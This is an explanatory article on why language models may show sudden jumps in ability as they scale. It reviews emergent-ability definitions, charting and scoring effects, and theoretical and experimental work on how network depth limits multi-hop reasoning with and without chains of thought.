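# Why language models may gain abilities suddenly as they grow: depth, memory and scoring

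## What counts as a jump, and what might cause one?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a passage of text will continue by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. It can write answers, essays or computer code by repeatedly choosing a piece, adding it to the passage and predicting again. As developers have built larger models, most measures of their quality have improved gradually. But on some tests, such as adding three-digit numbers, small and medium-sized models all do about as badly as guessing, while larger models of the same design do far better. Researchers disagree about why this happens, and about whether anything sudden happens in the models at all.

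### Language models and their scale

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. To predict the next token, a model does a long calculation with its parameters, the numbers that training sets. The calculation runs through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token, so a ten-token answer takes ten forward passes.

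Training means feeding the model a huge quantity of text and adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that come next in the text get higher probabilities. Developers track progress with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and at one tenth the loss would be about 2.3. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). "Scale" covers parameters, training data and training compute together.

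*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a family of eight OpenAI models, and popularised testing such models with few-shot prompting. The tester places some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before a new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Testers can also prompt a model to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. A result is poor if it is near the chance level, the score that guessing would earn. That level is 25 percent on a test with four options per question, and practically zero on a sum whose answer the model must write itself.

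The loss of the GPT-3 models fell smoothly as training compute grew, following the power law L ≈ aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two orders of magnitude beyond earlier work and saw only small deviations from it.

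A language model's loss can fall smoothly even when its progress on a particular task is uneven. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than single days. Jason Wei, in *Some intuitions about large language models*, treats the loss as a weighted average over an enormous number of small tasks. When the loss falls from 4 to 3, the model's arithmetic may improve a great deal while its grammar stays the same because it was already perfect.

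Arithmetic is the standard example. Ganguli and colleagues report that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less than 1 percent of the time on three-digit addition. The 13-billion model reached 8 percent and the 175-billion model 80 percent. On three-digit subtraction, the largest model reached 94 percent. The model had probably not memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, and the model's errors included missed carries, which suggests it was attempting to calculate.

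In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compared these results with those of other model families. Their test mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs. LaMDA, a Google model family, did so only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. At these sizes the models' scores had begun to rise, but their arithmetic was not yet reliable.

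The threshold for addition differs between the two families by a factor of about five, so it depends on the model as well as the task. On 14 other tasks, PaLM, a later Google family, beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues think better training data and a different way of splitting numbers into tokens may be among the reasons.

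### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues call an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. This is the most common definition in the academic literature, according to the survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it, but notes that whether these abilities appear suddenly is disputed.

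On its own, the sentence is rather weak. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the 2022 paper plainly relies on both. The paper claims that performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then rises sharply to well above chance, and that nobody could have foreseen this change by extending the trend of the smaller models.

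Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether anyone could predict it. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. A score could also climb slowly from a starting point that no one had been able to predict. So a critic who shows that a jump was predictable has not shown that it was gradual, or vice versa.

Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is probably the best illustration of the claim that jumps are unpredictable. Given one solved example, GPT-3 scored at chance even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without any such redesign, at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. GPT-3's flat scores had given Brown and colleagues little help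 in predicting this.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, by how scores changed as models grew. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and stayed near chance before rising on 67. No model beat chance on 45, and the other 40 fitted none of these descriptions. Two of the researchers sorted the tasks by eye, and the team concedes that "near chance" has no objective cut-off. They found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that jump. Tasks tagged as arithmetic jumped relatively rarely, which is surprising because arithmetic is so often used as the example.

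### Does the chart create the jump?

Charts of these results usually put scale on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the size by a constant factor. This can make proportional growth look sudden. If a score grew in proportion to the number of parameters and reached 80 percent at 175 billion, it would be about 6 percent at 13 billion and 0.6 percent at 1.3 billion. On a logarithmic axis, the curve would look nearly flat and then rise steeply at the right-hand edge. GPT-3's actual score on three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters was 8 percent, close to what proportional growth would give. The steepest part of the best-known curve is therefore weak evidence of a threshold.

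In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei responds by redrawing the arithmetic chart with a linear axis. The chart is harder to read, but it still shows a steep rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also argues that a logarithmic axis is the natural choice because developers increase model sizes by multiples. PaLM, for example, went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters.

GPT-3's few-shot scores on the easier task of two-digit addition support him. The scores and layer counts in the table come from Brown and colleagues, and the compute figures come from Wei and colleagues.

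| Parameters | Layers | Training compute (FLOPs) | Two-digit addition, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 24 | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 24 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 96 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100.0 |

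The score rises by less than one percentage point per additional billion parameters between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, then by about seven points per billion between 6.7 and 13 billion. The increase is not a straight line on either a linear or a logarithmic parameter axis.

The table also shows how few points such a curve is based on. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Some critics argue that with enough sizes in between, every jump would become a slope, since one extra parameter can hardly take a model from 50 to 90 percent. Wei accepts that this is reasonable in theory, but replies that the flat stretch would remain, and that extrapolating from it would still not have predicted the rise. He notes that researchers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with around a thousandth of the compute, while other behaviours can't be predicted even from models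 with half the compute.

That seems a fair defence of unpredictability, but a jump in this sense is a steep stretch of the curve after a flat one, not a literal break.

### Three things called a jump

People use "jump" to mean a sudden change in a score, in what models can do, or in one model during training. Much of the disagreement about jumps comes from switching between these meanings.

A jump in a score across model sizes is a sharp rise on a chart that plots the test results of separately trained models by size. A jump in ability is a stronger claim, that the larger models can do something towards which the smaller ones had made little or no progress. If the marking scheme is harsh enough, the score can jump while the underlying ability grows steadily. Nobody disputes that large models complete tasks that small ones cannot, as Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models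 Learn Unexpected Skills?* observes. The dispute is over how the ability developed. Some researchers also look for evidence beyond performance. Berti and colleagues side with a proposal that an ability is most convincingly emergent when there is evidence of an internal mechanism behind it. On that view, test scores alone could not settle whether an ability is emergent.

A jump during training happens within a single model of fixed size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in Pythia, a family of models with copies saved at many points in training. The study covered five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size, each from a different seed, or random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave the correct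 token stayed very small for much of the run, then jumped between one saved copy and the next.

The jump came at different times for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never came. It came earlier on average in larger models, and at 160 and 410 million parameters it occurred in all ten runs.

This matters for charts that compare model sizes, because they normally show only each model's final score. If larger models tend to learn a skill earlier in training, there will be sizes at which some runs have learned it by the end and others have not. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes this pattern in small models that had to generalise addition to longer numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, and the choice of random seeds could make the curve for the same task sharp or smooth. When a family has only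 one model per size, as GPT-3 does, readers cannot tell how much of its curve is due to this kind of chance.

### Four possible causes

Wei and colleagues wrote that there were few compelling explanations for jumps, and offered four tentative ones. Two concern the model's depth and memory, and the other two concern how testers score it.

Some problems must be solved in steps, each using the result of the one before. In written addition, for example, you need the carry from the units column before you can be sure of the tens digit. Within one forward pass, a model's layers also work in order, each using the output of the layer below. A task with *l* sequential steps might therefore require at least O(*l*) layers, a number that grows in proportion to *l*. A model with too few layers would fail, and a somewhat deeper one could succeed.

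Memory matters most for questions about the world. A model that answers without looking anything up must hold the facts in its parameters, perhaps in compressed form, and a larger model has room for more of them. This might explain results on broad exams such as MMLU, a test of 57 subjects on which models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues apply this explanation only to world knowledge, but it can be extended to grammar, since grammatical rules and their exceptions also take up room in the parameters. Wei has guessed elsewhere that small models may learn only simple correlations in text because they have less capacity, while large ones learn complex heuristics.

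Exact match scores an answer 1 if the whole of it equals the target and 0 otherwise, which makes it a severe test when answers are long. As a model grows, it can get more and more of the tokens right and still score close to zero until it often gets every token in an answer right. Its steady improvement then appears as a long flat stretch in the score followed by a sudden rise.

Scoring only the final answer can hide progress even when that answer is a single token. A model that gets the first four of five steps right and the last one wrong scores zero, the same as a model that gets every step wrong.

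Wei and colleagues thought the scoring explanations were incomplete at best. Jumps also appear on classification tests, where there is no long answer to match, and strict scoring of the final answer does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance. They did find that on six of the tasks with jumps, the loss was already improving while the scores stayed flat. This supports the scoring explanations but does not show when a score will jump.

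Depth and memory are hard to tell apart for a more practical reason, which is that the GPT-3 models grew in depth, size and training compute together. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the number of layers rises from 40 to 96 and the training compute rises nearly fourteenfold. To find out which kind of growth mattered, researchers need models that differ in depth but not in size, or tasks for which they can work out the required number of steps in advance.

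## Does a problem with more steps need a deeper network?

The steps in some questions are easy to count. To answer "Who is the mother of the husband of the sister of the father of Ann?", you find Ann's father, then his sister, then her husband, then his mother. Each lookup is called a hop, so this is a four-hop question. If *l* sequential steps need on the order of *l* layers, as Wei and colleagues suggested, a four-layer network should be able to answer it but a three-layer one should not.

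### One lookup per layer

GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM are all transformers. In a transformer, every token has its own vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and a further calculation then processes each vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector.

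Suppose that the parameters store four facts about Ann's family, and that each layer can look up one fact. The question then passes through the network like this:

| Layer | Person it starts from | Relation it looks up | Person it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | father | Ben |
| 2 | Ben | sister | Clara |
| 3 | Clara | husband | David |
| 4 | David | mother | Eva |

A three-layer network gets only as far as David. A lookup needs both a relation and a person. The relation, "mother", is in the question, but David's name becomes available only after layer 3, so no layer is left to look up his mother. The network has to guess, and if there are 100 possible answers, it will be right about 1 percent of the time.

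On a test of four-hop questions, networks with one, two or three layers would therefore score about 1 percent, and a network with four layers would score 100 percent. The score jumps even though each added layer finds one more person in the chain. Giving credit for each correct name along the way would make the score rise with every layer, so the depth explanation partly overlaps with the one about scoring only the final answer.

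The argument depends on two limits that a transformer doesn't necessarily have: each layer contributes only one useful lookup, and the lookups happen in the order of the chain.

### Joining partial chains in parallel

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied chains whose facts are in the prompt rather than in the parameters. The input is a string of letters. Each hop goes from the current letter back to its most recent earlier occurrence, then to the letter just after it. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the first hop starts from the last letter, *a*, goes back to the *a* in sixth place and lands on the *b* after it. The second hop starts from that *b*, goes back to the *b* in fourth place and lands on the *c* after it, so the two-hop answer is *c*.

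Sanford and colleagues constructed a transformer that solves a task with k hops using ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, even though the task seems to need k steps in a row. log₂ k is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to k, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each layer needs only one attention head, and the vectors do not have to get longer as k grows. The transformer needs so few layers because every position in the string builds its own part of the chain at the same time.

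For eight hops, call the last letter P0 and the places that the chain visits P1 to P8. In layer 1, each position copies the letter just before it. In layer 2, each position finds the most recent place where the copied letter matches its own, which is where one hop leads. P0 now points to P1, P1 to P2, and so on. Every further layer doubles the length of the pointers:

| After layer | Length of each pointer | P0 points to | P4 points to |
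|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 hop | P1 | P5 |
| 3 | 2 hops | P2 | P6 |
| 4 | 4 hops | P4 | P8 |
| 5 | 8 hops | P8 | not needed |

In layer 5, the network follows P0's pointer to P4 and copies the pointer stored there, so P0 now points to P8. The network built the second half of the chain at P4 while it was building the first half at P0.

If the network made only one hop per layer after the same two opening layers, it would need nine layers for eight hops. A number of hops that is not a power of two needs no extra layers. For 11 hops, the network combines pointers of 1, 2 and 8 hops, again in five layers. At 1,000 hops, the doubling method takes 11 layers and the hop-by-hop method takes 1,001.

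Sanford and colleagues also trained transformers with two to six layers on a mixture of tasks from 0 to 16 hops, using strings of 100 letters. The four-layer network did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8, and the six-layer network up to 16. Attention patterns in the trained networks closely matched the pointers in the construction, which suggests that the networks had learned the doubling method.

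Under this law, a test with a fixed number of hops would still show a jump. For eight-hop strings, the jump would come when the model goes from four layers to five. Five layers is fewer than one per hop, and adding a single layer lets the model solve problems of several new lengths.

In theory, a network can also exceed the doubling rate. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated the maximum number of steps in one forward pass, under idealised rules for how attention moves information and with vectors as long as necessary. For L attention layers, the maximum lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, so five layers would allow between 15 and 40 steps. The exact number depends on the order of the facts in the prompt. If they follow the order of the chain, a position can join its piece of the chain to one neighbouring piece per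 layer, doubling its length. In some other orders, it can join pieces at both ends at once, tripling its length. Tian and colleagues report that a trained three-layer network reached the predicted maximum.

Recurrent networks, an older design, cannot do this. They read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed-size memory forward. Sanford and colleagues proved that they need at least k layers to follow k hops, one for each step, unless the memory grows with the length of the string.

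### Could a transformer manage with fewer layers still?

A problem with more steps probably does not need a deeper network if the network is narrow. Sanford and colleagues compare a transformer to a group of computers, each with a small memory, that exchange messages in rounds. Such a group can imitate any transformer whose vectors are not too long, in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers.

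Suppose the computers are given N points joined into either one large ring or two rings of half the size, and must determine which. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to log N. Sanford and colleagues show how to rewrite the ring question as a k-hop string. A narrow transformer that solved k-hop with depth growing more slowly than log k would therefore refute the conjecture.

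A network is "narrow" here if its width (the length of its vectors) times its number of heads grows more slowly than k. The bound doesn't apply to a very wide network because such a network could, in principle, gather the whole input into one vector and compute the answer there.

Substituting width for depth takes a lot of width, though. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a single attention layer needs a size of at least order n log n to apply two functions in a row, each defined on n items. That is roughly the number of bits in a complete table of one function. For 1,000 items, the table would have 1,000 entries of about 10 bits each.

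*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) measures a layer's size as heads × width × precision, where precision is the number of bits in each stored number. This product is the amount of information the layer can deliver to one position. The task is depth-first search, which explores N linked points by following one path as far as it goes before backing up. To choose the next point, a single layer must deliver on the order of N² bits. Two layers can do this with about N log N bits each, and adding more layers exponentially increases how far ahead the search can look.

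### When the facts are in the parameters

Ann's question differs from the letter strings in two ways. The facts about her family are in the parameters, and each hop uses a different relation. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, proved a bound for questions of this kind:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The product of the number of layers L, the precision p in bits, the width d and the number of heads H must grow at least in proportion to the number of hops k. This bound holds for the worst-case set of relations, provided there are at least k + 2 people.

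The proof works by counting bits. In the question, the relation words come before "Ann", and tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens, so the network computes the same thing at the relation words whoever the question is about. All the information about the relations has to travel from those words to the last four tokens, which are the name, the question mark, "Answer" and the colon. Each of the H heads in each of the L layers can send d numbers of p bits to each of these tokens, for a total of 4LpdH bits. Those bits must describe the combined relation, "mother of husband of sister of father", well enough to give the right answer for every possible person.

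Yao and colleagues then choose two relations whose combinations are hard to summarise. The first moves everyone one place round a circle. The second sends the first person in the circle to a dead end, which neither relation leads out of, and leaves everyone else where they are. There are at least (3/2)ᵏ ways to string together k of these relations without using the second twice in a row, and each string has a different overall effect. Telling that many apart takes k × log₂(3/2) bits, which is more than k/2. So 4LpdH must be at least k/2, and rearranging gives the formula.

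The proof also assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. The heads may gather different information for different relations, but not for Ann and for Bob. Without this assumption, the network would not have to send one description that serves everybody. Yao and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because they see no obvious benefit to attending differently for different people, but it is not known whether the bound holds without it. They cite a proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that does not make this assumption, but that proof concerns a more complicated task in which every function takes a second input.

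The formula is also very weak for networks of realistic size. The smallest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a width of 768 and 12 heads. With 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only when the chain has more than about 1.2 million hops. It describes how the required depth grows as chains become very long, but it does not show that a four-hop question needs more than one layer.

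### Why the two results do not conflict

The doubling network keeps its width and number of heads fixed as k grows, and its precision rises only with the logarithm of the string's length. The product of its layers, precision, width and heads therefore grows far more slowly than k, which appears to violate the bound Yao and colleagues proved.

But the letter-string task is different because each place in the string leads to exactly one other, so a single pointer can summarise any stretch of the chain. The last position then attends to the place its pointer indicates, which depends on where the chain began. The bound assumes that attention does not depend on the starting place.

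In the family question, a network that combined "father" and "sister" before using Ann's name would have to work out the aunt of every person it has stored. The result would be a table with one entry per person, which for thousands of people is too big for a narrow network to pass from one position to another. With only five people, the table would be small enough to pass, and joining pieces in parallel would work again. This is why the bound requires more people than hops.

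Some relations also have shortcuts that work for any number of items. Going up three floors and then two more is the same as going up five, so a network can add up a long list of such moves without following them one by one.

Problems therefore do not always need one layer per step. This requirement is most plausible when the steps use arbitrary facts stored in the parameters, and the networks that Yao and colleagues trained on such facts looked them up layer by layer.

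### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought can overcome the limit without adding layers. A three-layer network that cannot answer the question about Ann in one forward pass can write that Ann's father is Ben, then start its next lookup from Ben. Each token it writes allows another forward pass, so the number of steps that can build on one another grows with the length of the text.

In theory, writing out intermediate steps greatly increases what a transformer of fixed depth can compute. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a model can simulate any Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) with T gates if it writes T steps, according to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Yuan, Sun and colleagues. Shorter chains help less. The gain is modest if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion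 to the input length, the model can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check.

However, written steps do not replace layers one for one. Sanford and colleagues proved that a narrow one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to solve k hops. Eight hops take five layers in a single pass, or at least eight written tokens with one layer. The model can also make a mistake at each written step.

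### What happens when the chain disappears

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, asked how well a trained transformer can do after its written steps are removed. They modeled a forward pass as a shallow circuit, whose depth stays fixed however long the input is. Each gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates can count. A task's "ceiling" is the best accuracy that a circuit of a given depth and limited size can reach on it.

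They prove three theorems about chains of thought, which hold however the transformer was trained:

- If a tester replaces the chain with something that does not depend on its content, such as filler tokens, accuracy cannot stay above the ceiling.
- A shallow circuit cannot write convincing copies of a useful chain. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, its chains must differ from the model's own by at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling.
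- Once the chain is complete, one more forward pass is enough to read the answer from it, so the work that needs many steps has already happened in the chain.

The same limit applies to latent reasoning if the model feeds hidden vectors back into itself only a fixed number of times. Filler tokens don't help because they make the computation wider but not deeper.

To test this, He and colleagues needed a task with a known limit on how accurate a fixed-depth network can be. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that you can make with an even number of swaps, which mathematicians call the group A₅. The model receives a list of n rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as all of them in order. As n grows, the accuracy limit falls to 1.67 percent, the same as guessing, provided that a standard conjecture called TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ is true. Roughly, the conjecture is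 that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. He and colleagues list it as open.

Small four-layer transformers that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement scored 100 percent at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced this chain of running results, the scores fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 percent. Models trained on lists of 32 with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers also did far worse without their chains, scoring under 2 percent instead of 71 to 80 percent.

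Networks that had never learned to write a chain show how far a single pass can go. He and colleagues gave them the correct running result at every position during training, so a lack of feedback was not the problem, and measured how many rearrangements they could follow before losing track:

| Layers | Rearrangements followed in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

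For a given depth, the number of steps a network could follow levelled off, however long the list was. But even a two-layer network followed about eight steps, and the number of steps per layer rose from about 4 to nearly 14 as the networks got deeper. This is much better than one step per layer, but it falls short of the letter strings, where the number of steps could double with each added layer.

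The results for full-size language models are harder to interpret. He and colleagues put the same problem into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With its full chain, the largest scored 62 percent on lists of four and 29 percent on lists of eight. Without a chain, no model scored above 3 percent at any length. Limited depth cannot explain this, since a trained two-layer network can follow eight rearrangements. The models did just as badly on two control tasks whose ceiling is 100 percent. They had not learned to do these tasks in one pass, but the results don't show that they couldn't learn to.

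The same caution applies to the tests on ordinary mathematics. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chains changed scores by at most 4.5 points, but shuffling individual tokens lowered them as much as deleting the chain. The models clearly depended on what they had written. But nobody has calculated the ceiling for these problems, so the models may have been able to find some of the lost answers in a single pass. Without their chains, the four models still solved between 13 and 33 percent of MATH-500, and the largest did best.

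### What this predicts about jumps

If the conjecture about circuits is true, depth sets a hard limit on some tasks. A network of any fixed depth and size would be unable to work through a long enough list of rearrangements in a single pass, however it was trained. A test whose lists are all the same length could then show a jump in scores as networks become deeper.

Addition, the standard example of a jump, does not need a deeper network as the numbers get longer. As He and colleagues note, even circuits of fixed depth that cannot count can add two numbers of any length. The circuit results therefore do not support Yuan and colleagues, who include multi-digit addition among the things that transformers of fixed depth cannot compute. A network can work out all the carries at once instead of column by column, because a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to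 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 276 + 128, for instance, the hundreds column receives a carry because the units add up to 14 and the tens to 9.

The theory doesn't explain why GPT-3 improved so much at two-digit addition between 32 and 40 layers. Its smallest version already had 12 layers, which would be enough for 12 hops at one lookup per layer, or 2,047 with the doubling method. Most test questions need far fewer steps than either figure, so we can't use either law to predict the size at which a real model will start to answer them.

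The choice of questions also affects how well a shallow circuit can do. He and colleagues show that if almost every list contains at most three rearrangements that move anything, a shallow circuit can pick those out and combine them. The ceiling on its accuracy then rises to nearly 100 percent, although the general problem is as hard as before. A benchmark that seems to require many steps may contain such shortcuts.

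Even when a network is deep enough, training may not find the solution. In one control task, He and colleagues used a different group, A₄ × Z₅, which also has 60 elements. A shallow circuit can solve this task perfectly, but networks trained without a chain reached only 25 percent accuracy on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on the list's order, which left four possibilities, and guessed among those.

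He and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks on A₅ to write only some of the running results. Every network that skipped any results stayed at chance, even if it had to combine only a few rearrangements per pass. Four-layer networks given feedback at every position had tracked about 30 rearrangements in one pass, so networks of that depth should have been able to handle at least the shorter gaps.

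## Do language models gain multi-step abilities by becoming deeper?

The GPT-3 family is a poor test of the depth explanation because other dimensions of the models grew along with depth. Accuracy on two-digit addition jumps between the 6.7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. The larger of the two has 40 layers instead of 32, but it also has a width of 5,140 instead of 4,096 and 40 attention heads instead of 32. The amount of training data doesn't differ, since Brown and colleagues trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens.

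The few models that share a depth had similar scores. Those with 350 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters all have 24 layers, and they scored between 3.5 and 4.5 percent. The 2.7- and 6.7-billion models both have 32 layers, and the larger one scored only three points higher despite being 60 percent wider. The three largest increases all come between models that differ in depth. The depth explanation predicts this pattern, but the deeper model in each of those pairs is also wider, so an increase in size alone could also produce these jumps.

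The largest model, GPT-3, also fails at problems that seem much too short to use up its 96 layers. It got 21.3 percent right on an arithmetic test with sums such as 6 + (4 × 8), which take two operations in order. Its scores also depended heavily on the prompt, even though the number of layers stayed the same. On four-digit addition, it scored 4 percent with no solved examples, 14 percent with one and 25.5 percent with many.

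### Training on chains of two, three and four facts

Yao and colleagues avoided the confound by training networks of a single size from scratch. They used the 12-layer design of the smallest GPT-2 and taught the networks invented facts about 500 people, divided into five levels of 100. Each person below the top level has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "adviser", each to a randomly chosen person one level up.

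The training text contained a paragraph of facts about each person, along with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and their answers, which did not name the intermediate people. The test questions combined facts from the training text in new ways, and the network had to answer in one forward pass. Guessing at random among the 100 people at the right level would score 1 percent.

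There are 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, and training on half of them was enough for a nearly perfect score. The same number of three-hop or four-hop questions taught the network almost nothing, so Yao and colleagues gave it more. The table shows the percentage of new questions it answered correctly, averaged over three seeds:

| Training questions | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
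|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40,000 | – | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6 | 3.7 |
| 400,000 | – | 100 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3 |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100 |

Three hops required 10 times as many questions as two hops, and four hops required 100 times as many. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the factors were 5 and 20. These figures are rough because Yao and colleagues tried only a few amounts of data, but each extra hop clearly multiplied the number of questions needed.

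In the last column, the score stays within a few points of chance while the data grows fiftyfold, then jumps from 6 to 100 percent when the data doubles. The network has 12 layers and the same number of parameters throughout, so more training data alone can cause a jump. This can't explain the GPT-3 curve, since those models all saw the same amount of text, but it may matter for differences between model families, such as PaLM's lead over larger models.

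Extra depth did not appear to reduce the amount of data needed either. Yao and colleagues repeated the small-world experiment with the designs of GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, which have 24 and 36 layers instead of 12. All three sizes scored between 9 and 11 percent on four-hop questions with 10 times the two-hop data, and above 96 percent with 20 times. The larger networks had only one run each.

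Each extra hop requires much more data, which could be because a longer chain has more facts to join or because there are many more possible chains. To separate these explanations, Yao and colleagues kept the questions at four hops but restricted which relations could appear in the first two. When they allowed only one relation in each of those positions, 20,000 questions were enough, but the number needed rose quickly as they allowed more. They conclude that the number of combinations is the main cause. With 20 relations at every hop, there are 160,000 possible chains from each person, compared with 400 in the most restricted version, the same as for ordinary two-hop questions. However, the restriction may also have made the task easier in another way, because if the first two relations never change, a network can learn them as one relation and skip a lookup.

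The order of the questions also made a large difference. Yao and colleagues trained a network on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. To master the task, the network needed 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 easier ones, compared with 2 million four-hop questions when it was trained on those alone. Mixing the same questions together from the start helped only modestly.

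### Where each lookup happens

Yao and colleagues then examined the network that had learned to answer four-hop questions, starting with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's vectors. They trained one probe for each person in the chain and applied it at every layer and token. The probes could reliably identify all four people only at the last token, just before the answer.

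A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so the researchers also ran a test called activation patching. While the network processed a question, they replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from another question. That question had a different person at one hop and the same people at the others. They measured how far this lowered the probability of the correct answer. Replacing the first person mattered most in layer 1 and little after that. Replacing the second person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later people mattered in deeper layers. The network was following the chain in order, roughly as in the example about Ann's family.

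Yao and colleagues repeated the patching on copies of the network saved during its 40,000 training steps. The layers for the first three people all started to matter at around step 17,000, so the network did not learn the lookups in order. When it saw easier questions first, it learned them one after another.

If each hop uses its own layer or two, a network with too few layers should fail. Yao and colleagues tested this in the small world with as much data as the 12-layer network had needed. Guessing would score 2 percent.

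| Layers | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 96 | 55 | 38 |
| 4 | 97 | 100 | 83 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

To score above 90 percent, the network needed one more layer than there were hops. This is good evidence that depth can limit a trained network, although the shallower networks also had fewer parameters. However, scores on four-hop questions pass through 25, 38 and 83 percent before reaching 95 as layers are added, rather than jumping straight from chance to perfect. The effect also ends by five layers, while the smallest GPT-3 model has 12.

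### A task with a minimum number of layers

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, argues that some sudden gains in ability must be real because some tasks require a minimum number of layers. The task in the paper is to follow a chain of facts in the prompt, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?" A transformer with fewer than log₃(2D) layers cannot follow a chain of D steps.

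For simplicity, the proof assumes that one position in the text can attend to another only if they already share some information, such as the same letter or neighbouring places, and that it then copies everything stored there. Under these assumptions, as in the analysis by Tian and colleagues, the known stretch of the chain can at most triple with each layer. A chain of five steps needs at least log₃ 10 ≈ 2.1 layers, so two layers are too few. The true minimum may be higher, since a real network can't copy without limit.

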